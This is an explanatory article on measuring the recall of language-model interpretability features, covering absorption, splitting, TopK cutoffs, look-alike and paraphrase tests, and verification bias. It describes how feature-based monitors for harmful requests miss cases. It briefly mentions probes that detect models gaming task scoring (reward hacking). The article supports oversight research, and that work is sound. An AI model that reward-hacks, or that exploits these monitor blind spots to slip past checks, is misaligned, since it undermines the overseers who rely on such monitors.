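# Estimating the recall of language model features without reference labels

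## What recall is and why features have no labels to measure it with

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers at each of its layers before it outputs the next word. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, look among these numbers for ones that track something a person could name, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in a piece of code or a request for help with a crime. They call such a number a feature and read it as a sign of some concept, which is a property of the text. A feature fires on a text when its value rises above some threshold.

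Anyone who wants to use a feature needs to know its precision, which is how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and its recall, which is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. One can estimate precision by reading some of the texts on which the feature fires. Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the texts that contain the concept but on which the feature doesn't fire, and these are scattered among a far larger number of texts without the concept.

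A company that screens its traffic with a "harmful request" feature lets through every harmful request that the feature misses. An auditor who searches a model's conversations with the same feature will undercount these requests.

### Where features come from

The best-known source of features is the sparse autoencoder, a simpler network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of the method. The method addresses an old problem, which is that a model's own units often respond to several unrelated things. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) traces its rationale to the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a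 direction in the space of activations and keeping most features at zero at any moment.

The autoencoder tries to undo this packing. Take the activation vector x at one token (a word or a piece of a word). The encoder computes from it one number for each of the autoencoder's latents, its internal units:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ:

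x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights so as to minimise, on average over many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum after it penalises latent activity, which pushes most latents to exactly zero on most tokens, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to train autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token. Some later designs drop the activity penalty and allow a fixed number of active latents instead.

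This objective does not include any concepts. People assign a concept to a latent afterwards, when they, or a language model they use, read the texts on which the latent fires and write down what those texts have in common.

A feature can also be a neuron, a unit in one of the model's own layers, which likewise outputs one number per token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that small sets of neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a grammar task about as well as equally small sets of autoencoder latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

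A probe is a direction in activation space that researchers fit to labelled examples. Its value on a token is the projection of the token's activation onto that direction. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team finds it more urgent to inspect internal activations now that models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

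*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls all of these "units", where a unit is any scalar function of the network's input. Defining recall requires no finer distinction.

Defining recall requires a precise meaning for "fires". Write a(t, j) for the feature's activation at token j of text t. The feature fires on t if a(t, j) exceeds a stated threshold τ for at least one j. For an autoencoder latent, τ can be zero, because the latent is exactly zero most of the time. A neuron is hardly ever exactly zero, so τ has to be higher. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that the neurons of one open model exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, which suggests setting thresholds near those percentiles. One neuron may therefore supply two features, one at each end. Oikarinen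 and colleagues count a fixed top fraction of activations as firing and tune the fraction on a small validation set.

Raising τ can stop a feature from firing on some texts but can't make it fire on new ones, so recall can only fall or stay the same. Precision usually improves, because weak activations tend to be the doubtful ones. Templeton and colleagues found that their features fit their labels less well as activation weakened. Text length matters too, since a longer text gives a feature more tokens on which to fire. A recall figure means little without its threshold, concept and corpus.

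### Four rates from one table

In an invented example, a corpus holds 1,000,000 snippets of text, and 10,000 of them contain the concept, such as a harmful request. The feature fires on 6,000 of these and on 1,500 snippets that do not contain the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Feature silent | 4,000 | 988,500 | 992,500 |
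| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of concept-containing texts on which the feature fires, here 6,000 of 10,000, or 60%. The other 4,000 are misses, so the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall, is 40%. The feature fires on 7,500 texts in total, and precision is the share of those that contain the concept, 6,000 of 7,500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of texts without the concept on which the feature does not fire, 988,500 of 990,000, or about 99.85%. Prevalence is the share of all texts that contain the concept, 1%.

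That high specificity means little. When a concept is rare, a feature gets a high specificity just by seldom firing, and one that never fired would have a specificity of 100% and a recall of zero.

Running the model over this corpus gives a researcher the totals at the right-hand end of the first two rows, 7,500 snippets where the feature fires and 992,500 where it doesn't, but not how many in each row contain the concept. The researcher can estimate the split of the 7,500 in an afternoon by reading 200 of them drawn at random. About 160 will contain the concept, which puts precision at 80%, give or take five or six percentage points.

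Reading 200 random silent snippets also takes an afternoon, but it gives a very unreliable estimate of recall. Only 4,000 of the 992,500 silent snippets (0.4%) are misses, so a sample of 200 contains 0.8 on average. The reader has about a 45% chance of finding none and estimating recall at 100%. Finding one miss gives an estimate of about 4,960 misses in the corpus and a recall of 55%, while finding two gives about 9,925 misses and a recall of 38%. To find 40 misses, as many as there were errors among the 200 firing snippets, someone would have to read close to 10,000 silent ones.

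The same difficulty shows in a formula that follows directly from the definitions:

recall = precision × firing rate ÷ prevalence

In the example, recall is 0.80 × 0.0075 ÷ 0.01 = 0.60. Estimating precision takes few labels, and measuring the firing rate takes none. Prevalence is harder to estimate because it also depends on how many of the texts where the feature doesn't fire contain the concept. With no information about those texts, recall could be anywhere from 0.6% (if all of them contained the concept) to 100% (if none did).

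Looking only at the texts a feature fires on also cannot reveal that its label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is given six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires only on the dogs and the cat. Every picture it fires on fits the label "pet", but also fits "animal", even though the unit is silent on half of the animals. They also tested real units in vision and language models by replacing the labels of the correct concept with a random superset twice as large, which should lower a good score. The score that uses only firing inputs did not drop for any unit, and could not have, because extra labels can only raise the share of firing inputs that carry one. Yet they estimate that perhaps the most common way to evaluate such labels is to show people strongly activating inputs and ask whether they fit the label.

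Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round. They call the share of firing inputs that contain the concept "recall", and the share of concept-bearing inputs on which the unit fires "precision". They treat the task as simulation, predicting from the concept whether the unit fires, so the firing counts as the truth and the concept as the prediction. If one instead treats the feature as a classifier for the concept, the names swap. Their appendix gives the conversion and calls the choice arbitrary. In their usage, the invented feature would have a recall of 80% and a precision of 60%. "Specificity" can also be confusing, because Templeton and colleagues use it for the requirement that the concept be reliably present when the feature is active, which is precision. The invented feature has a precision of 80%, but its specificity in the usual sense, the share of inputs without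 the concept on which it doesn't fire, is 99.85%.

### The same table in medicine

Doctors who evaluate a diagnostic test fill in the same four cells, with patients in place of texts.

| Diagnostic testing | Language model features |
|---|---|
| Patient | Text |
| Disease | Concept |
| Index test (the test under evaluation) | Feature |
| Positive or negative result | Feature fires or is silent |
| Reference standard | Judge, a person or a language model |
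| Sensitivity | Recall |
| Positive predictive value | Precision |

The terms specificity and prevalence stay the same. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) defines the reference standard as the benchmark, normally the best test available for the disease, against which a study scores the index test. A reference standard is a gold standard only if its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%.

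Medical studies often lack a reference standard that is accurate and applied to every patient. Sometimes only some patients receive the gold standard test, because it is expensive or invasive or because patients refuse it. Analyzing only those patients can then introduce verification bias. In other studies, the reference standard itself misclassifies people. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reviewed 209 articles on these problems. They found 51 statistical methods for studies with a gold standard that covers only part of the sample, seven corrections for a reference standard with known error rates, and four approaches that combine several imperfect tests. They note that clinical researchers have made limited use of many of these methods, perhaps because the methods are complex.

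A study of a language model feature usually has both problems, because the judge has seen few texts, mostly ones on which the feature fires, and makes mistakes on those. An index test costs money for every patient, but running a feature over another million snippets takes little compute, so verdicts from a trustworthy judge are much scarcer than feature outputs. The concept that a feature is supposed to detect also usually comes from somebody's interpretation of the feature, whereas whether a patient has tuberculosis does not depend on how doctors interpret the test.

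### Why no gold standard exists

Most concepts have no labelled corpus, and an autoencoder can produce millions of latents, which people interpret as concepts ranging from a bridge to deception. The Anthropic team's earlier work concentrated on features for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences, where the characters themselves show whether the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues say this approach does not carry over to more abstract features, because it is hard to measure rigorously whether a concept is present in a text. They examined a few features more closely by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 to 3, using only examples on which the feature had fired. They report that they had more difficulty measuring recall, which they call sensitivity, because it is hard to produce texts about a concept in an unbiased way. Instead, they did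 a spot check and found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, which is encouraging for those sentences but does not give a recall rate.

More recent and more impressive figures do not establish recall either. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons, and the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with random text as the comparison. Random text rarely contains the described concept, so the test includes few passages that could reveal a miss, where the description fits but the neuron doesn't fire. Probes do have labels for the examples researchers fitted them to, but their recall on those examples may not hold on a different corpus that has other ways of expressing the concept.

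Even if someone paid for labels, they would have to decide what to label, and the concept is itself a guess from examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature's description a hypothesis about its behaviour. The wording of that description can change the measured recall, as one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows. Templeton and colleagues first saw it fire on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. It also fired on similar slips in other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid arguments to a function, but not on a typo in English prose. Every misspelling in ordinary prose would count as a miss if the label were "typo" but not if it were "error in code", so the same feature would have a different recall under each label.

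Automatic labelling doesn't solve this problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite earlier findings that automated explanations of neurons often fit poorly and change with the dataset the examples come from. There may not be a single correct label either. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron responds to one concept or several can depend on what one chooses to count as a concept.

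A miss can therefore mean either that the feature failed on a text it should have caught or that the label describes more than the feature detects. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent something narrower than their top examples suggest. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid written labels for this reason and still find that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The distinction makes no practical difference for a monitor, since the harmful request gets through either way, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to replace the feature or rename it.

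Nobody has a list of the variables that a real model uses, so researchers can't compare a feature with those variables instead of with human concepts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When they made some directions much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them the frequent ones. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would ordinarily take as a good sign.

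The same team also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding the directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. So even when the texts that activate a latent make sense to a reader, that is weak evidence that the latent matches anything the model uses. An inactive latent is also weak evidence that information is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against equating the two, since a concept may be spread over several latents or carried by a more specialised one. Low recall for a "harmful request" feature is therefore evidence that the feature detects harmful requests poorly, but it doesn't establish whether the model represented the requests that the feature missed.

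## Why features miss, and how their misses are measured now

Training pushes an autoencoder to keep its latents off, sometimes even on texts where the language model does represent the matching concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a common result called feature absorption, in which a latent that seems to stand for a general concept fails to fire on some of the texts that contain it, and a more specific latent fires instead.

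### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption using the first letter of a word, a concept that needs no judge because the spelling shows whether it is present. They gave Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, prompts that state the first letters of a few words and then end just before the first letter of a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the model's activations at the new word. Then, for each letter, they searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the same model, for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. They scored the probes and the latents on words held out from the probes' training.

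The letter latents did worse than the probes in every autoencoder. They tended to have high precision and low recall when the autoencoder kept few latents active per token, and low precision and high recall when it kept many active.

Latent 6510 in one early-layer autoencoder looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.81. It fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires on that word instead. The direction that latent 1085 adds to the reconstruction is only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

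The team set latent 1085 to zero to test whether the model uses that contribution. This reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed only the S direction from latent 1085's output, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model contained the information that "short" begins with S, but in a latent that a reader would label "short".

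### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that absorption lowers the training loss. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. An ordinary S-word such as "snake" has the activation f₁. The word "short" has f₁ + f₂, because it always starts with S. Let δ, a number from 0 to 1, be the degree of absorption, and give the two latents these weights:

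S latent: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

"short" latent: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

On "snake", the S latent's activation is (f₁ − δf₂) · f₁ = 1 and the other latent's is 0, so the autoencoder rebuilds f₁ exactly. On "short", the S latent's activation is (f₁ − δf₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ and the other's is 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is again exact, whatever δ is. The reconstruction error therefore doesn't favour any value of δ. The penalty on latent activity does, because the total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, which is lowest when δ = 1 and the S latent is silent.

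| Word | Activation | S latent | "short" latent | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake", any δ | f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "short", no absorption (δ = 0) | f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "short", full absorption (δ = 1) | f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Some autoencoders, like the one described earlier, multiply each latent's activity by the length of its decoder direction when computing the sparsity penalty. With full absorption, the penalty on "short" is then √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the penalty of 2 without absorption.

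The team trained a small autoencoder on artificial data to see whether it would learn this solution. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%. When the two occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered both. When the specific feature occurred only together with the general one, the latent for the general feature did not fire on inputs that contained the specific one. It fired on 20 of every 25 inputs that contained its concept, a recall of 80%. Its precision was still perfect, so someone reading only the inputs on which it fired would have found nothing wrong.

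Absorption can also be partial. In an experiment where the general feature varied in strength, the general latent still fired alongside the specific one, but only at 0.22 instead of 1.00. Once the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent stopped firing. With a threshold slightly above zero, the weak activations would also count as misses.

To count absorption in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the probe gets right while all the latents for that letter are silent. They call such a word absorbed if a single other latent affects the model's answer much more than the rest and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The rate is

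absorption rate = absorbed words ÷ words the probe gets right

Every absorbed word is a miss, so the letter latents' recall on the words the probe gets right can be at most one minus this rate. The team found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models, and found more of it in wider or sparser ones. They think their count is too low because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed direction and words where the letter latent fires weakly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a graded measure of how much other latents contribute to the probe direction when the main ones fall short, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts. Both measures start from a probe, which needs labelled examples, so neither can find absorption for a concept that nobody has labelled.

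### Splitting, cutoffs and broad labels

Feature splitting also lowers recall, but is easier to notice. In one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L, one for words with a capital L and one for words with a lowercase l. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split as a broad set of inputs covered by several latents with almost no overlap. Each latent then has low recall for the broad concept, but together they have about the recall a single latent would have had. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by training a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split.

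A feature may also miss a text because its activation falls just short of a cutoff. This happens readily in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each input, so whether a latent fires depends on the scores of all the others. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, followed individual latents from a sentence to a paraphrase of it. One latent ranked 128th on the original sentence, the last rank kept, but fell to 155th on the paraphrase and dropped out. Of the latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

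Other misses come from a label that is too broad, such as "typo" for the feature that detects errors in code. These misses are not caused by another latent absorbing the feature or by a cutoff that is set too high.

### One silent feature or a silent dictionary

A feature's miss matters much less in practice if another relevant feature covers it. In the invented corpus, the "harmful request" feature misses 4,000 of 10,000 harmful requests. Suppose a more specific feature, such as one for a particular kind of fraud, fires on 2,500 of these, and no relevant feature fires on the other 1,500. The single feature's recall is 60%, but the group's is 85%, so the dictionary as a whole misses only 15%. However, if the specific features also fire on 3,000 more harmless snippets, using the group lowers precision from 80% to 65%.

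This calculation assumes we know which features belong to the group. Hundreds of latents may fire on a single token, so a latent firing on a missed text is not evidence that it belongs to the group. Nothing about latent 1085, for example, would suggest that it belongs in a detector for the letter S.

The dictionary may also have gaps. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah points out that an autoencoder with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude has information about small coffee shops there. He infers that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found, most of them very rare. A group of features can't recover these misses, because the autoencoder has no latent for the information, but a probe might if the model represents the concept.

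### What to decide before measuring

Before measuring recall, researchers have to write a definition of the concept that is detailed enough to settle borderline texts. For a "harmful request" feature, the definition should specify whether a novelist's question about poisons counts, and whether a passing mention counts as much as a text devoted to the subject. Writing the definition after looking at the misses is risky, because researchers can then word it to exclude them.

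Measured recall also depends on the unit scored. Chanin and colleagues scored single words. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, label whole documents by taking each latent's highest activation over all tokens. This is more forgiving, because a feature has to fire only once per document. If a feature fires independently on 30% of a concept's mentions, it will fire in 83% of documents with five mentions. The document is the natural unit for a monitor that flags conversations, but someone studying how the model processes each mention needs recall per mention.

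The best threshold depends on how meaningful a latent's weak activations are. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) asked people to pick out the one text in five on which a latent doesn't fire. People succeeded 64% of the time on average and 78% where the latent fired most strongly, compared with 20% for guessing. When a language model did the task, its accuracy on the most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even at weak activations. A threshold of zero seems reasonable for these latents, but others may need a higher one.

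One also has to choose between a single feature and a group. A concept that people find simple may be a combination of several things inside the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the example of "the letter L", which may be "capital L or lowercase l". In the same audit, classifiers that used one latent of a Gemma Scope autoencoder averaged 72% accuracy on a standard set of classification tasks, and those that used five averaged 85%. On a larger collection of 113 datasets, the gain was smaller, from 76% to 80%. These figures are accuracies, not recalls, but they suggest that one latent often detects a concept incompletely. The group should be chosen on data separate from the data used to estimate its recall, because adding features until the known misses disappear would lead to an overestimate of recall on new texts.

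The corpus has to match the intended use, as the conflicting results below show, and be large enough to contain the concept. The model version matters too. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) studied autoencoders applied to models with half their weights removed to save computation. They warn that latents can go silent after such a change without the usual aggregate scores revealing it. They write that an autoencoder can score 0.99 on preserving the model's behaviour while 5% of its latents behave incorrectly.

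### Searching a corpus for the concept

Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson reported an early attempt to measure recall for abstract concepts, also in Anthropic's 2024 notes. They reasoned that a language model can recognise a concept more easily than it can write examples of it in all its forms and in realistic proportions, so they had Claude search ordinary text for examples.

The team's prompt gave Claude a snippet and a concept, and asked it to reason before scoring the snippet's relevance from 0 to 10. They first tried this on snippets where the relevant feature was active. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed, and human spot checks were reassuring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each for four concepts. These matched four features that the team had earlier presented as examples from Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to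 yield enough snippets, which left brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.

The team counted a feature as firing if it was active on any token of a snippet, about as lenient a rule as possible, and kept only snippets with a score of 9 or 10. Even so, the highlighted features usually did not fire. The brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about molecules that stop nerve fibres growing through scar tissue, which Claude had given a 10. The tourist attractions feature did not fire on a narration about Angkor Wat.

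Other features fired on more of the relevant snippets. The highlighted ones ranked in the top 0.1% to 10% of all features by that count, but far from the very top. One feature, for descriptions of the history of tourist attractions, fired on every snippet with a score of at least 9, but missed some when the team lowered that threshold. The most responsive feature for brain sciences seemed to track accounts of experiments on human subjects, some of which had nothing to do with the brain. A feature can thus have high recall for a concept because it responds to something broader or merely related.

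The team also looked at which features fired on the missed snippets. One, for example, favours text close to the word "brain", often where the original feature does not fire. Plots of the 50 most responsive features showed that different features covered different types of snippet. These look like narrower features that share a topic, but the team could not account for all clear instances of a concept by combining interpretable features, so the dictionary as a whole may miss some of them.

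These results were preliminary, covered only three features, and treated Claude's ratings as the truth. If Claude scored some irrelevant snippets 9 or 10, the features had fewer real misses than it appears. The Angkor Wat snippet is debatable, since Claude wrote in its reasoning that the text did not explicitly discuss tourism. But the nerve-fibre passage is plainly about neuroscience, so errors in Claude's ratings can't explain all the apparent misses.

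### Testing look-alikes and paraphrases

Tian and colleagues used a different method that needs no labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it fires, ten with the highest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for ten new texts with the same common traits and as much variety. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They left out written descriptions of the feature because including them made the new texts less likely to activate it. Many of the descriptions were apparently too general.

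On Gemma-2-2B, features had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The decline remained when the team adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in a separate set of smaller autoencoders of seven designs. At a given width, autoencoders with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity, which fits the pattern in the first-letter test.

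Most features scored well, but some interpretable ones did not. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. With only ten look-alike texts per feature, some of these low scores could be due to chance. A feature that really fires on 80% of look-alikes would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Chance can hardly explain scores of 0.2 or less. But for three of eight interpretable features that scored zero, the team suspected that the generated texts were at fault because they put the activating words at the start, without the context the feature needs.

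A low score could also mean that the generated texts were poor imitations. To check this, annotators rated 102 texts against a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". So most of these failures were genuine misses, at least for interpretable features, the only kind checked.

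The averages leave out many features. The team required at least 15 firing examples in two million tokens, which excludes rare features. They also required a feature to still fire on at least 90% of its own examples after they trimmed these to about 20 tokens. The filters removed 51% of features at the 65,000 width and 79% at the million width, so the figure of 0.85 to 0.87 describes only about a fifth of the features in the widest autoencoders, probably the simpler ones. The choice of cutoff did not change the trend with width, but filtering can greatly change the average sensitivity. For the 112 smaller autoencoders, the team's appendix gives an average of 0.83 before filtering and 0.98 after.

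More recent work uses paraphrases instead of look-alikes. Huang and colleagues measured how often a feature that is active on a text remains active when the text is reworded. In TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, features that were active on more than half of inputs almost always remained active. Rarer features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, remained active 65% of the time in a small autoencoder and 58.5% in a larger one. On a bigger set of texts that the team had not used to make design choices, the larger autoencoder's rate was 46.7%. Among newer models, the rate was about 65% to 67% for Gemma-2-9B and 93% to 99% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

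Huang and colleagues also varied the width and the number of active latents separately. The rarer features lost 14.8 percentage points on average when the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128, while width made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues found the reverse on both counts. But the two teams measured different things. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a text and gave the autoencoder the average, whereas Tian and colleagues checked individual tokens. Also, because features are sorted by how often they fire, the "rare" group may contain different features at each setting. It isn't yet clear whether allowing more active latents would raise or lower the recall of a given feature.

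Even a small addition to a text can stop latents from firing. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five adjectives before a noun and recorded which of the noun's latents stopped firing on it. If latents stood for separate concepts, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". In Gemma 3 270M and other models, the active latents changed much more than people's sense of the concept did. Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK autoencoder, because once k latents are active, a new one can only fire by displacing another.

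### Why the corpus search and the look-alike test disagree

Turner, Jermyn and Batson found that features mostly don't fire where their concept is present, while Tian and colleagues found that they fire on about nine in ten suitable texts. The results probably differ mainly because the samples do. Turner, Jermyn and Batson took the concept as it occurs in a corpus, in whatever form, while Tian and colleagues took texts that resemble those on which the feature already fires. Medical researchers call this a difference of spectrum. A test that detects nearly all patients with advanced, typical disease may detect a much smaller share in a clinic where most cases are early or unusual.

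A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the texts that contain a concept come in several kinds, where kind s makes up a share wₛ of them and the feature fires on a fraction rₛ of that kind. Recall in the corpus is the weighted average

R = Σ wₛrₛ

Among the concept-bearing texts on which the feature fires, kind s has the share wₛrₛ ÷ R, so kinds that the feature handles well are overrepresented. If look-alikes keep these proportions, the share of them that activates the feature is

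Σ wₛrₛ² ÷ R = R + Var(r) ÷ R

where Var(r) is the variance of the firing fractions across kinds. A variance can't be negative, so under this assumption the look-alike test never gives a figure below the corpus recall. The two agree only when the feature does equally well on every kind.

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests in the invented corpus are blunt and 4,000 are indirect. The feature fires on 95% of the blunt ones (5,700) and 7.5% of the indirect ones (300), which gives the same 60% recall as before. A look-alike test would give about 91%. Choosing mostly the strongest activations as examples, as Tian and colleagues did, would probably raise that figure further.

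Spectrum may not explain the whole gap, since the studies also used different models and autoencoders, and one looked at three features while the other averaged over hundreds. They also measured different things. Tian and colleagues deliberately excluded misses caused by a broad label, because they wanted to measure sensitivity as if every feature had a perfect description that covers no more than its examples do. That suits someone judging the quality of an autoencoder, but a company that screens for harmful requests needs the corpus figure, because its users will send requests that resemble the feature's examples and requests that don't. Paraphrase tests have the same limitation as look-alikes, because they too start from texts on which the feature fires. If a feature never fires on some kind of harmful request, neither its examples nor faithful imitations of them will include that kind.

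## Checking silent texts as well as firing ones

Finding every kind of miss requires checking texts on which the feature is silent. Doctors likewise need to check patients who tested negative, and they have a simple correction for studies that checked too few of these patients. We assume for now that the judge never errs.

### The patients who don't get a biopsy

Doctors screen men for prostate cancer by measuring the protein prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in their blood. They confirm the cancer with a biopsy, but recommend one only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. A study that evaluates the PSA test only on biopsied men therefore includes many of the cancers the test detected but few of those it missed, so it overestimates the test's sensitivity. This error is called partial verification bias.

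Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate verification bias with an invented scan for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three quarters of patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. The 50 detected cancers therefore represent about 67 in the full group, while the 5 missed ones represent about 50, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. The bias makes specificity look too low, at 58% among the biopsied patients compared with 91% after correction.

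Doctors often have to leave some patients unchecked. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that when a PET scan shows no hot spot, nobody knows where to take the tissue sample. Other procedures are too risky for patients who are probably healthy. Sometimes the reason is unknown. In one prostate study they describe, 54 of the 145 men who qualified for a biopsy never had one.

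The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial came closer to checking everyone. It followed 18,882 healthy men for seven years and recommended a final biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis. *Beyond PSA* (Al Barajraji, Coscarella et al., 2025) reports that a PSA threshold of 4.1 had a sensitivity of 20.5% in this trial. It also cites a meta-analysis of men whom doctors had referred for examination, which found a sensitivity of 93% at a threshold of 4.0. Verification bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two groups of men differ. The mix of cancers matters too, since sensitivity in the trial was 50.9% for the most aggressive cancers. But undetected cancer below the threshold is clearly common. The sensitivities in *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* are too high because they come from a study that did not biopsy men with a PSA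 below 3. In the prevention trial, 17% of men with a PSA that low had cancer.

### The same habit in interpretability

Interpretability researchers often look only at the texts on which a feature fires most strongly. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, the prompt for writing feature descriptions contains examples on which the feature "activates strongly", and in one experiment each set of ten examples came from the top 100. In the invented corpus, the top 100 would be about 1% of the 7,500 snippets on which the "harmful request" feature fires.

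Other evaluations include silent texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 firing texts per feature, 50 random silent ones, and up to 50 silent ones on which a similar feature fires. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of testing whether a description predicts when a feature fires, but it would be a poor way to estimate recall. For the "harmful request" feature, 50 firing snippets would contain about 40 harmful requests, and 50 random silent snippets would contain 0.2 on average. Dividing 40 by 40.2 gives a recall of 99.5%, although the true figure is 60%.

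The size of the error depends on how much more likely the judge is to check a firing text than a silent one. Let v₁ be the share of firing texts that the judge checks, v₀ the share of silent texts, and R the true recall. If the judge picks texts at random within each group, the naive recall, which uses only the checked texts, will come out close to the value given by

naive odds = R ÷ (1 − R) × v₁ ÷ v₀

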